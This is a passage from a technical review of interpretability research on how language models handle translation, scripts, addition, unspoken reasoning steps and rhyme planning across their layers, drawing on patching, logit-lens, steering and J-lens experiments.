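| Answer position | 12–16 | lemon, in Italian |
| Answer position | 17–31 | book, in Italian |
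| Word to be translated | 0–15 | book, in Chinese |
| Word to be translated | 16–31 | lemon, in Chinese |

Between layers 12 and 16 (depths 0.38 to 0.5), a patch at the answer position changes the language but not the concept. A patch on the word changes the concept but not the language, provided it starts before layer 16. Patching the word after that layer has no effect, apparently because the answer position already has the necessary information from it.

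The language reaches the answer position before the concept does, but this order is compatible with the model formatting the answer last. In the notation $t=g(c,s)$, the model has the language $s$ by about depth 0.4, receives the concept $c$ at about 0.5 and produces the word $t$ later. It can represent which language is required before it has the word, just as someone can know that a reply must be in Italian before they know what to reply.

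These depths don't hold for every model. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B had a less pronounced range of layers in which a patch changed only the language, which suggests that the two computations overlap more in these models.

At the answer position, no patch produced "book" in Chinese. Once the state there contains the concept, a patch transfers both the concept and the instruction to write Italian, so the result would be the same if the state already contained the finished word "libro". That is less likely because the logit lens still favours English at these depths, but a patch that moved only the concept would be stronger evidence. In a game, patching between prompts that differ in both move and notation would address the same gap.

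Dumas and colleagues tested whether a concept depends on language by averaging the states of the same word over five input languages and patching in the average. This made the model more likely to give the right Chinese word. If each language had its own version of "book", averaging them should have blurred the meaning. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise.

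One of the five input languages was Chinese, so the average included a state from the same word that the model had to write, which could account for some of the gain. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to write a dictionary definition in English, and the patched state was an average over the word in Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean. The definitions were about as good as those the model wrote when it saw the English word, or slightly better. All the words were simple, mostly things that can be drawn, and Dumas and colleagues warn that complex or culture-specific concepts may behave differently.

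### English in longer texts

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, dispute that the concepts are independent of language. They let four larger models write freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each written word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71 percent of the words in Gemma-2-27B and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, English equivalents appeared first for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" or "le".

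The difference between kinds of words makes sense if late layers translate content. "Du" has little meaning for earlier layers to represent, and the choice between "du" and "de la" depends on the French noun that follows. It would therefore be too simple to say that every word in running text starts as a concept and gets its form at the end.

Schut and colleagues' causal evidence comes from steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's state to shift its output. To get a vector for a topic such as animals, they compared the states for sentences about it with the states for other sentences. They then steered the model towards the topic and an output language at once, and counted a success if the topic word appeared in a coherent sentence. Vectors built from English sentences worked best, even better than vectors built from sentences in the output language. They argue that in a universal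 concept space, vectors from all languages should work equally well.

That may be too strict a test for a shared space. A model trained mainly on English probably represents English sentences more accurately, so vectors built from them would be less noisy even if every language used the same directions. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that languages do share a space. It mixed the states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in another language in various proportions. The answer's accuracy stayed roughly between those for the two languages, and only the output language changed, with a tendency towards English.

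All three studies place the content in an English-leaning region before the final word appears. They disagree about how much of that region is English, and the question remains open. Schut and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes.

### One language in two scripts

Translation replaces a word with another that rarely has exactly the same meaning. Transliteration changes only the script, as when Hindi is written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji et al., May 2026) examines how models choose between scripts.

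They first had models rewrite Malayalam words in five other scripts and applied the logit lens to the last ten layers. The lens often showed the word in Latin letters before the required script appeared. When Llama-2-13B wrote "kaduva", the Malayalam word for tiger, in Devanagari, the lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40 of 40. Across about 130 words, romanised pieces had a probability above 10 percent at noticeable rates for all five target scripts and in all five models.

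The romanised pieces carry form as well as content, because "ka" is already a spelling. They resemble the letters A to D that the lens shows in Olmo before the model writes an unusual label. The Latin letters may represent the sound of the word, or they may be the tokens that lie closest to it. Newer tokenisers split Devanagari characters into bytes, which have no sound of their own, so a lens that can only print tokens can hardly show the sound except in Latin letters. Gurgurov and colleagues caution that the lens can be poorly calibrated on intermediate states and treat its readings as "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence".

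To test causation, they added the average difference between Latin and native-script states to every layer, which switched the script of whole replies in both directions. Because this changed all layers at once, it can't show where the model chooses the script. To find where, they replaced the output of single attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the output from a run on the same prompt in the other script. The heads with the largest effect were in layers 20 to 30 of 32 (depths 0.63 to 0.94).

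Replacing five of these heads at every generated token turned Latin output into Devanagari for all 70 test prompts. Replacing them only at the first token did so for 36 percent, and replacing five random heads never did. Switching from Devanagari to Latin was harder. Replacing the same five heads worked in 77 percent of cases when done at every token and in 4 percent when done only at the first. Leaving the Latin script seems to depend on specific heads, whereas many components each contribute a little to writing in it. Heads found with Hindi and Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages tested, including Russian and Greek, so they appear to control script in general rather than particular words.

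This is good evidence that part of the late computation handles form, but weaker evidence that the content stays fixed, because the replies were long and open-ended. When asked in Marathi for a short story, the unpatched model began one about a small bird in a huge tree. With ten heads patched, it wrote in Latin letters, but the language changed to Hindi and the story was now about a child called Ravi. The heads may not have changed the meaning directly, since every token in a new script alters the input to the next pass. A test with one-word answers would remove this ambiguity.

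### When the right meaning doesn't reach the output

The late stage can fail even when the middle layers have the right answer. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) separates word-translation errors where the model never computes the meaning from those where it computes the meaning but fails to express it in the target language. The paper uses the logit lens to look for a correct answer in any plausible language at intermediate layers, and compares the best of those layers with the final output. Expressing the meaning in the target language succeeded for French and Indonesian but failed for Marathi, which has much less training text.

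Picking the best layer for each word overstates how well the middle layers do, because the correct word has many chances to appear. Still, Wendler and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same pattern in Estonian. On the fill-in task, Llama 2 7B never produced the right Estonian word, but the lens gave the right answer slightly more than zero probability in the layers where it reads as English.

A translation can fail even when the late layers haven't changed the content. If the model outputs "flower" when it should write Marathi, the meaning is right but the language is wrong, whereas if it outputs the Marathi word for "tree", the meaning has changed. Claim 3 is false only in the second case, but a count of errors includes both.

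### Words that are already in the prompt

All the translation prompts contain the meaning of the answer. "Fleur" means flower, so the model only has to recognise the word and carry its meaning to the answer position. The concept's early appearance is therefore much less surprising than an early choice of square in tic-tac-toe, where the model has to work out the answer from the premises in the prompt.

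For factual questions, *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) tracked the ranks of the correct answer in the question's language and of its English equivalent. Both ranks were poor in early layers and then improved together. They later diverged as the model moved towards the word in the question's language. This extends the sequence from translated words to recalled facts, although the evidence comes from token rankings, not an intervention.

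*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) used patching and found that, in models of the kind discussed here, the relation in the question (such as "capital of") reaches the last position first, then the language, and only then does the model retrieve the answer. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found. But the relation is part of the question. If $c$ means the answer, both studies find that the required language is in place before $c$ arrives.

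None of these tasks requires the model to work out an answer from several premises. They also provide no evidence that the model reaches a rough answer first, because "flower" is as specific as "花". Wendler and colleagues tracked only the correct word and its English equivalent, so their curves would not show whether the model had first settled on "a plant".

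## Addition: the rough size of a sum and its exact digits

Addition lets an experimenter measure how rough an answer is. If the correct sum is 95, then 92 is off by 3 and 45 is off by 50, whereas groups of board squares have no such scale. If claim 2 is right and models reach a coarse answer before the exact one, numbers near 95 should rank above other numbers in some middle layers, while the model has not yet settled on the exact sum.

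### Near misses in GPT-2 XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this pattern in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They trained the model further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260 so that every sum was a single token. It then got 99.7 percent of new problems right.

The logit lens, applied to every layer, showed that between layers 20 and 30 (depths 0.42 to 0.63) the top prediction was rarely right but often within 10 of the right sum. Chance alone can't easily explain this, even with the wider margin. If both numbers are drawn evenly from 0 to 260, the best fixed guess, 260, would be within 10 of the sum only about 8 percent of the time.

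The last digit was probably not readable in those layers. Only three numbers within 10 of 108 end in 8 (98, 108 and 118), so a guess with the right size and last digit should often have been exact. In this model, the size therefore appears to become readable with the logit lens before the last digit does, although the last digit could already be encoded in a form that the lens can't decode.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at how each block changes the scores of all the numbers. Feed-forward blocks mostly raised numbers close to the right sum. Attention blocks mostly raised numbers with the right remainder, such as all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. Both patterns can be written as waves over the number line, which Zhou and colleagues call Fourier features. In simplified form, the score of a number $n$ is

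$$\mathrm{score}(n)=\sum_T w_T\cos\frac{2\pi(n-s)}{T}$$

where $s$ is the right sum, $T$ is the period of a wave and $w_T$ is its weight. Suppose the sum is 108 and there are three waves, each with a weight of 1:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 98 or 118 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| 107 or 109 | −1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Without the long wave, 108 ties with every other number ending in 8. If the two short waves are removed instead, 108 leads 107 and 109 by only 0.002.

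The real model made much the same errors when Zhou and colleagues removed long waves, or short ones with periods of about 10 or less, from the output of its blocks:

| Removed from GPT-2 XL | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% |
| Long waves, feed-forward blocks | 35.9% |
| Long waves, attention blocks | 99.1% |
| Long waves, both | 5.9% |
| Short waves, feed-forward blocks | 98.1% |
| Short waves, attention blocks | 78.4% |
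| Short waves, both | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the feed-forward blocks made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. When the short waves were removed from the attention blocks instead, the errors were smaller than 6. So the model can get either the rough size or the last digit right while getting the other wrong. If it found the last digit by refining a rough answer, a wrong rough answer should have made the last digit wrong too. The last digit therefore doesn't seem to depend on the rough size, even though the size becomes readable first.

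This model had extra training in addition, but other models make similar errors without it. When GPT-J and Phi-2 got a sum wrong after seeing four solved examples, the error was a multiple of 10 in 93 percent of cases for GPT-J and 73 percent for Phi-2. That fits a model getting the last digit right and the rough size wrong, although a missed carry would also produce an error of 10. A GPT-2 XL model trained on addition from random starting weights had no prominent short waves and was often off by one, so a network can also learn to approximate sums without computing separate remainders.

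### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The researchers study a replacement model, in which a larger set of features replaces the feed-forward blocks. Few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the sum ends in 5". The researchers draw a graph of which features promote which others.

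In this graph, the sum comes from two main paths:

- **Size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5".

Together the two paths give 95. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if "near 92" covers 88 to 97, for example, the answer must be 95. The size path can be off by several units without changing the answer, and neither path has to carry the 1.

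Between the numbers and the sum, both paths pass through features that work like entries in an addition table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". A companion paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. If $f(a,b)$ is this total and each number contributes separately, then

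$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which add up to 4 and 6, so it can't detect a sum of 5 in one step. The size and the last digit both need the intermediate step, so this argument gives no reason to expect the size to come first.

The text gives the order of the features but not their layer numbers, though it reports that almost none of them represent the full sum until the very last layers. The replacement model also makes depth hard to interpret, because one feature can write to many later layers and so replace a computation that the original model repeats. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer showed a seven-step chain, which the standard version reduced to features in layer 1. An early feature in the graph is therefore not reliable evidence of the layer where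 the original model starts a computation.

The replacement is also incomplete. In the largest version for Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was about 22 percent. The graphs hold the attention patterns fixed and omit the computations that produce them, a limitation acknowledged in a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

For this reason, the researchers also tested the paths in the original model by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Doing this to the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9+9. The same change to "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6+6 would suggest 92, so the match between 98 and 9+9 may be partly luck. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path. This result agrees with the ablations in GPT-2 XL and is better evidence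 for separate paths than the graph.

Both "near 92" and "ends in 5" are coarse answers, so the circuit supports claim 2 in that partial answers come before the exact one. It doesn't support the more specific idea that the model first finds the approximate size and then fills in the digits.

### A sequence or two parallel paths

If a model refines a rough estimate of a sum whose correct answer is 95, a layerwise readout should show guesses near 95 while last-digit accuracy stays at chance (10 percent). If the model instead computes the size and the last digit in parallel, the last digit might become readable while the size is still wrong, so that a lens shows 45 or 25. The exact answer should appear once both parts are available. Numerical error alone would not reveal an early last digit, because 45 is further from 95 than 92 is. Experimenters should therefore plot size error and last-digit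 accuracy separately.

Even these two curves couldn't prove that the model first computes the size and then uses it to find the exact digits. Parallel paths can finish at different depths, which would explain why the size appears before the last digit in GPT-2 XL even though damaging the representation of the size leaves the last digit intact.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the rough size of a sum and its exact remainders come out of the same layer. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes an addition module in layer 18 of 32 (depth 0.56). The model represents each number as positions on several circles, and each position gives the remainder after division by a different number. For example, 17 is at position 1 on the circle for 2, at 7 on the circle for 10 and at 17 on the circle for 100. The module adds the positions on all the circles in parallel. The large circles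 are imprecise and place 16, 17 and 18 close together, but the small circles can correct this.

Probes of a closely related model partly confirm this depth. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509. Accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and was close to 100 percent from layer 19 (0.59). Because all ten sums begin with the same two digits, the probe only had to identify the last digit, although Yan describes the result as a readable sum.

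In another of Yan's experiments, probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits all became reliable only after about layer 28. Because the units digit was late too, this result is weak evidence that the rough size comes long after the exact last digit. The smaller training set may account for some of the delay, since this experiment used 1,000 problems and the other used 4,000 for each range of sums.

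In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose instead that models compute each digit of a sum separately. In Llama 3 8B, they found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, in the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 to 24 (0.47 to 0.75 of the model's depth). In their example, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, but replacing the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773 changes the answer to 573. Across 200 pairs of additions, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51 percent of cases for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds.

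Swapping the hundreds neurons made a change in the hundreds digit alone 46 percentage points more likely, but a change in both the hundreds and tens digits only 5 points more likely. If a single path carried the size of the sum, replacing that size should change both digits together. However, Baeumel and colleagues chose these sums so that no column produced a carry. They report that problems with carries use the same mechanisms, but the columns must then interact somewhere, because fully independent columns would turn 36+59 into 85 instead of 95. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

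### What the late layers still have to do

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives the account closest to the original hypothesis. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models represent numbers as a generalised helix, which combines circles like those in Llama with a straight line for size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 (depths 0.5 to 0.64) build the helix for the sum. Blocks 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then read from this helix and raise the scores of the output tokens.

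It may seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that almost no feature represents the full sum until the very last layers, partly because the two differ in what counts as having the answer. All the circles together can determine 95 at mid-depth even if no single feature stands for 95. By the standard of claim 1, the sum is present there if a simple probe can separate it from both 94 and 85.

In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward block in layer 33 (0.69) still favoured even numbers over odd ones, and the one in layer 45 (0.94) favoured numbers with the right last digit. Haiku combines the sum's rough size and last digit late to single out one number. On both accounts, late layers are finishing the calculation rather than formatting its result, because choosing between 95, 94 and 85 changes the answer itself.

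In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logit lens first ranked the correct sum highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 (0.94). This is well after the layers where Yan's probes could distinguish neighbouring sums. The delay could come from a change in how the model encodes the sum, from combining its rough size with its exact digits, or from both.

In Goodfire's experiments with months, the answer is a name instead of a number. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, computes 14 and converts the result to February. The same module therefore serves answers written as numbers and as names. When Goodfire changed the module's output, the month changed too, although this required making the circles many times larger than normal. The conversion changes the number as well as the wording, since 14 has to become 2 before it can become February.

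Errors on longer sums show how much can remain unsettled even at the final layer. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers, which it writes one digit at a time from the left. Each digit depends on its own column and on the carry from the columns to its right. For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the value coming from the right is

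$$\Phi=\frac{14}{10}+\frac{11}{100}=1.51$$

The carry is the whole part, 1, and the digit is 1+3+1+1 = 6.

Wen and colleagues found that the final-layer states vary smoothly with $\Phi$, as if the model estimated it and then rounded down. Errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. If the estimate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, a true value of 0.98 leads to a false carry about 34 percent of the time, while 0.5 almost never does. A false carry makes the model's digit off by one. Here a rough quantity helps determine an exact digit, much as the size path does in Haiku. But the analysis covers mainly the final layer, so it doesn't show whether the model made its estimate at mid-depth or only near the output.

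## Unspoken intermediate steps and words planned in advance

Some questions require a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to a spider and from the spider to 8. Like "Japan" in the question about sushi, "spider" is a premise for the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, studies many such steps, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so their layer 38 is at depth 0.38.

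### Noise, concepts and the next token

When prompted to "Count to five and introspect deeply", Sonnet 4.5 only counts to five. After the noisy first third of the layers, the J-lens readings include "halfway" and "done", which fit the progress of the count, and words such as "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness", which fit the second instruction. In the last few layers, the token the model is about to write replaces these words.

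Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the workspace and the last layers the "motor" regime. They put the boundaries at depths of about 0.38 and 0.92, based on several statistics of the J-lens:

- The lens's top tokens almost never include the model's actual next token in the early layers. They do so slightly more often through the middle range, and much more often in the last few layers.
- The scores start to peak sharply on a few tokens about a third of the way through, and become less peaked near the end.
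- In the middle range, the same word tends to stay on top at neighbouring positions. In early and late layers it changes from token to token.

These statistics all depend on the lens, which may simply be inaccurate in early layers, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the token vectors for two countries,

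$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In early layers, the state at that position moved smoothly from country B to country A. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So something in the model does change near depth 0.38, although what it settles there is the reading of an input word, not an answer. The experiment doesn't test the boundary at 0.92, which Gurnee and colleagues themselves describe as "somewhat post-hoc". They also don't know how the pattern changes with model size, and on GPT-2 the J-lens did worse than the logit lens.

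The terms "workspace" and "motor" come from a comparison with the brain. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared channel that many specialised brain processes can read. In the invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two of the neuroscientists behind a leading version of this theory objected that a draft of the paper hadn't shown the abrupt, all-or-none entry that the theory predicts. They accept that the later experiment with mixed countries points in that direction. In the same collection, Butlin and three co-authors write that it is unclear what "broadcast" means in a network without clearly separate modules.

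These objections don't affect the readings at each depth, but they are a reason not to infer much from the names. "Motor" suggests a decision that has already been made and only needs carrying out, which is the claim that the hypothesis about late formatting needs evidence for.

### Whether the last layers format an answer

J-lens readings must turn into the next token at the end of any transformer. A change to the final state at one position changes that same state by the same amount and has no effect on the final states at later positions:

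$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{L,t}}=\begin{cases}I & \text{if } t'=t\\ 0 & \text{if } t'>t\end{cases}$$

Averaged over positions, this is a multiple of the identity matrix $I$. The normalisation removes the factor, so the lens gives the model's own output. (For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measure effects on the second-to-last layer instead, which only moves the convergence one layer earlier.) A few layers before that, the model has little left to add, so the readings are already close to the output. A "motor" regime is therefore not evidence of formatting. It matters more where the regime begins and how its tokens relate to the earlier ones.

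In the counting example, the next number is unrelated to "consciousness", not another way of writing it. The same is true of a prompt in which Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, and then switched to "edly", the rest of the word. The model was representing two separate things, a fruit and the word ending it was about to write.

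A better test uses an answer that appears in the middle layers in a different form from the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). The swap changed the concept but kept the language, which no patch at the answer position did in the translation experiments of Dumas and colleagues. However, this is a single example, and the swap covered every token position.

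Gurnee and colleagues also found components that seem to do the conversion. They examined features that approximate the model's feed-forward blocks, like those in the addition graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another back. For one feature, the J-lens decoded the reading direction as "water" in several languages, along with common French words such as "avec" and "dans", and the writing direction as "eau". This is close to the function $t=g(c,s)$, because the feature takes a concept and a required language and promotes the start of the right word. Two similar features handled "amour" and "jeu". These three selected features show that the model contains the kind of step that claim 3 requires, but not how much of the late computation works this way.

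### The answer can come last

For problems with several steps, late layers do more than format the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token of the prompt, the J-lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

To check this order, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states over many prompts where the first sum was 21 and over many where it had another value, then added the difference between the averages to the state at a single layer. This changed the answer accordingly at around layer 71, but not at earlier or later layers. Changing 42 in the same way worked at around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

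The result for 21 is especially convincing because late patches usually succeed, and this one failed. The model had apparently already used the 21 by then. The success with 49 near the output was expected, but its failure at earlier layers suggests that the model hadn't yet computed the answer and had only an intermediate result at depth 0.71. For this sum, claim 1 appears to be false, and the calculation ends in layers that, under the hypothesis, should only handle formatting.

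It is less clear whether the model had a rough answer earlier. All three numbers rose in the ranking together early in the middle range, then separated. This could be a first approximation to 49, or the lens could be ranking numbers higher in general. Comparing 49 with distant numbers such as 94 would help distinguish these explanations. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the 40 characters in a line of text, the lens also showed 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". These nearby numbers look like a coarse answer, but they appeared alongside "forty" in the intermediate layers, not clearly before it.

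For the question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". At "color", the model has represented only the kind of answer needed, since the word would fit just as well if the question were about Neptune. "Color" is therefore not a coarse answer, even though it is a category that contains red.

### Swapping an intermediate step

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" in Sonnet 4.5, the model answered 6 instead of 8. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing each intermediate step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the new step became the model's top prediction 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

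The model seems to use "spider" before it has the answer, "8", because swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. If the first swap had changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because the same number can be substituted at different steps. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 in the calculation above raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swap had merely pushed 63 towards the output, both changes should have favoured the same answer.

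Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, emphasises a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. According to Anthropic, this means that several computations read the same representation. But across all 16 types of question tested, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, the standard swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials and a double-strength swap in 101. The standard swap worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words.

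Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-lens directions, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for the number tokens. The circles that Goodfire found in Llama would be one such representation. A failed J-lens swap in a game with numbered squares would therefore be weak evidence that the model hadn't chosen a square.

The lens can also show information that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 had the word "Spanish" in its J-lens readings whether it had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the language it named to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The language of a reply is part of its surface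 form, so at least in this task, the model controls that form through something other than the "Spanish" direction. An experimenter who relied on the J-lens to find where the model chooses its output format could miss the relevant computation.

### What survives suppression

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any tokens among the top ten in the model's normal output, to disturb its reasoning and not its final choice of words.

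Even the heaviest version of this had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5's scores for multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment, grammatical acceptability and finding answers in a passage. But its two-step reasoning score fell to nearly zero, and its scores for translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced the ones it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

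The exam results leave open whether the model can answer multiple-choice questions without settling on an option in the middle layers. The procedure was designed to spare likely output tokens, such as the letter of the right option, and it could also have missed a representation like "the first option", which has no single token.

A smaller experiment is more informative about claim 4. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. They then removed the J-lens direction for the implied answer, here "France", in one of two ranges of layers:

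| Direction removed at | When asked to name the implied answer | When asked to name something else |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 38–54 | almost no change | wrongly says the implied answer about five times as often |
| Layers 75–92 | says it less often | says it even less often than before |

The direction for "France" appears to promote the word itself in the late range, but in the early range it helps the model avoid the word, which requires representing the concept without preparing to output the word. This difference in function fits the idea that concepts come before output words.

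But it also weakens claim 4, because the model could still output "France" after losing the early direction. Later layers may have restored the country from another copy in the state or from the tokens of the description, or they may never have depended on the early direction. Finding "France" in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the final answer comes from there.

### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

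A model that writes rhyming verse has to prepare the last word of a line several tokens in advance. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed those features, the model more often ended the line with other rhymes, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

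Sonnet 4.5 also planned a rhyme in advance in the J-lens experiments. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning", so the planned word also affected the words leading up to it.

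Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds and averaged the states at the end of those lines. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they added

$$s=1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{ight}}-\bar h_{\text{ing}}\big)$$

to the state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all but the models that were worst at rhyming, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one.

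Another test checked whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line that a model had written, then had the model fill in the ending. Every model tested produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The remaining words had evidently made that rhyme more likely, even without the first line.

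The steering results are weaker evidence of a plan than they seem. If a line ends in "night", its last word already has the sound "-ight", so the steering vector may only change the model's information about which sound it has to rhyme with. The model could then work out the rhyming word later. The swaps in Claude avoid this problem because they changed the chosen word without changing the required sound. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", and "fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night".

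The steering experiment also can't show at what depth the model makes the choice, because Maar and colleagues used whichever layer and position gave the strongest effect. It does suggest that whether the model settles form or content first depends on the task. A plan to end in "-ight" narrows down how the last word sounds but leaves its meaning open, so here the model may settle part of the surface form long before the content.

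When the answer to a question is a noun, a model needs some information about that noun before it writes the article, for example to choose "an" over "a" in "an elephant". Maar and colleagues found that steering at the end of the question changed the answer and also affected the words leading up to it. At the position where the model predicts "an", the next token is an article, but the content of the answer is an animal.

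Dong and colleagues (2025) studied planning by predicting the length and content of a reply from the model's hidden states at the prompt. Such predictions can succeed merely because the prompt contains good clues to the reply, so on their own they can't show that the model has made a plan or uses one.

### Why the answer position is not enough

All these plans are at token positions before the planned word, so an experimenter who read only the position just before "light" would think the choice was made later than it was. The same can happen with short answers. In seven prompts, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of an item, such as an animal, without revealing it yet. In the version trained as an assistant, the item it later named was already at or near the top of the J-lens ranking while the model was processing the user's message, which was usually not the case in the version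 without that training.

Attention can carry such a choice to the position where the model uses it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to the states at the user's message. The model named the concept only at the point in its reply where it had to report what it had detected. They then switched off the 1 percent of attention heads in the middle range of layers that were best at copying J-lens directions between positions. The model's rate of reporting the added concept fell from 54 to 9 percent, while switching off random heads from the same layers didn't lower it.

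An onset layer measured at the colon of the tic-tac-toe prompt is therefore only an upper limit on the depth at which the model chose a square. The attention block in layer $\ell+1$ reads the output of layer $\ell$ at earlier positions, so a choice made at one of those positions reaches the colon at least one layer later, and possibly many layers later.

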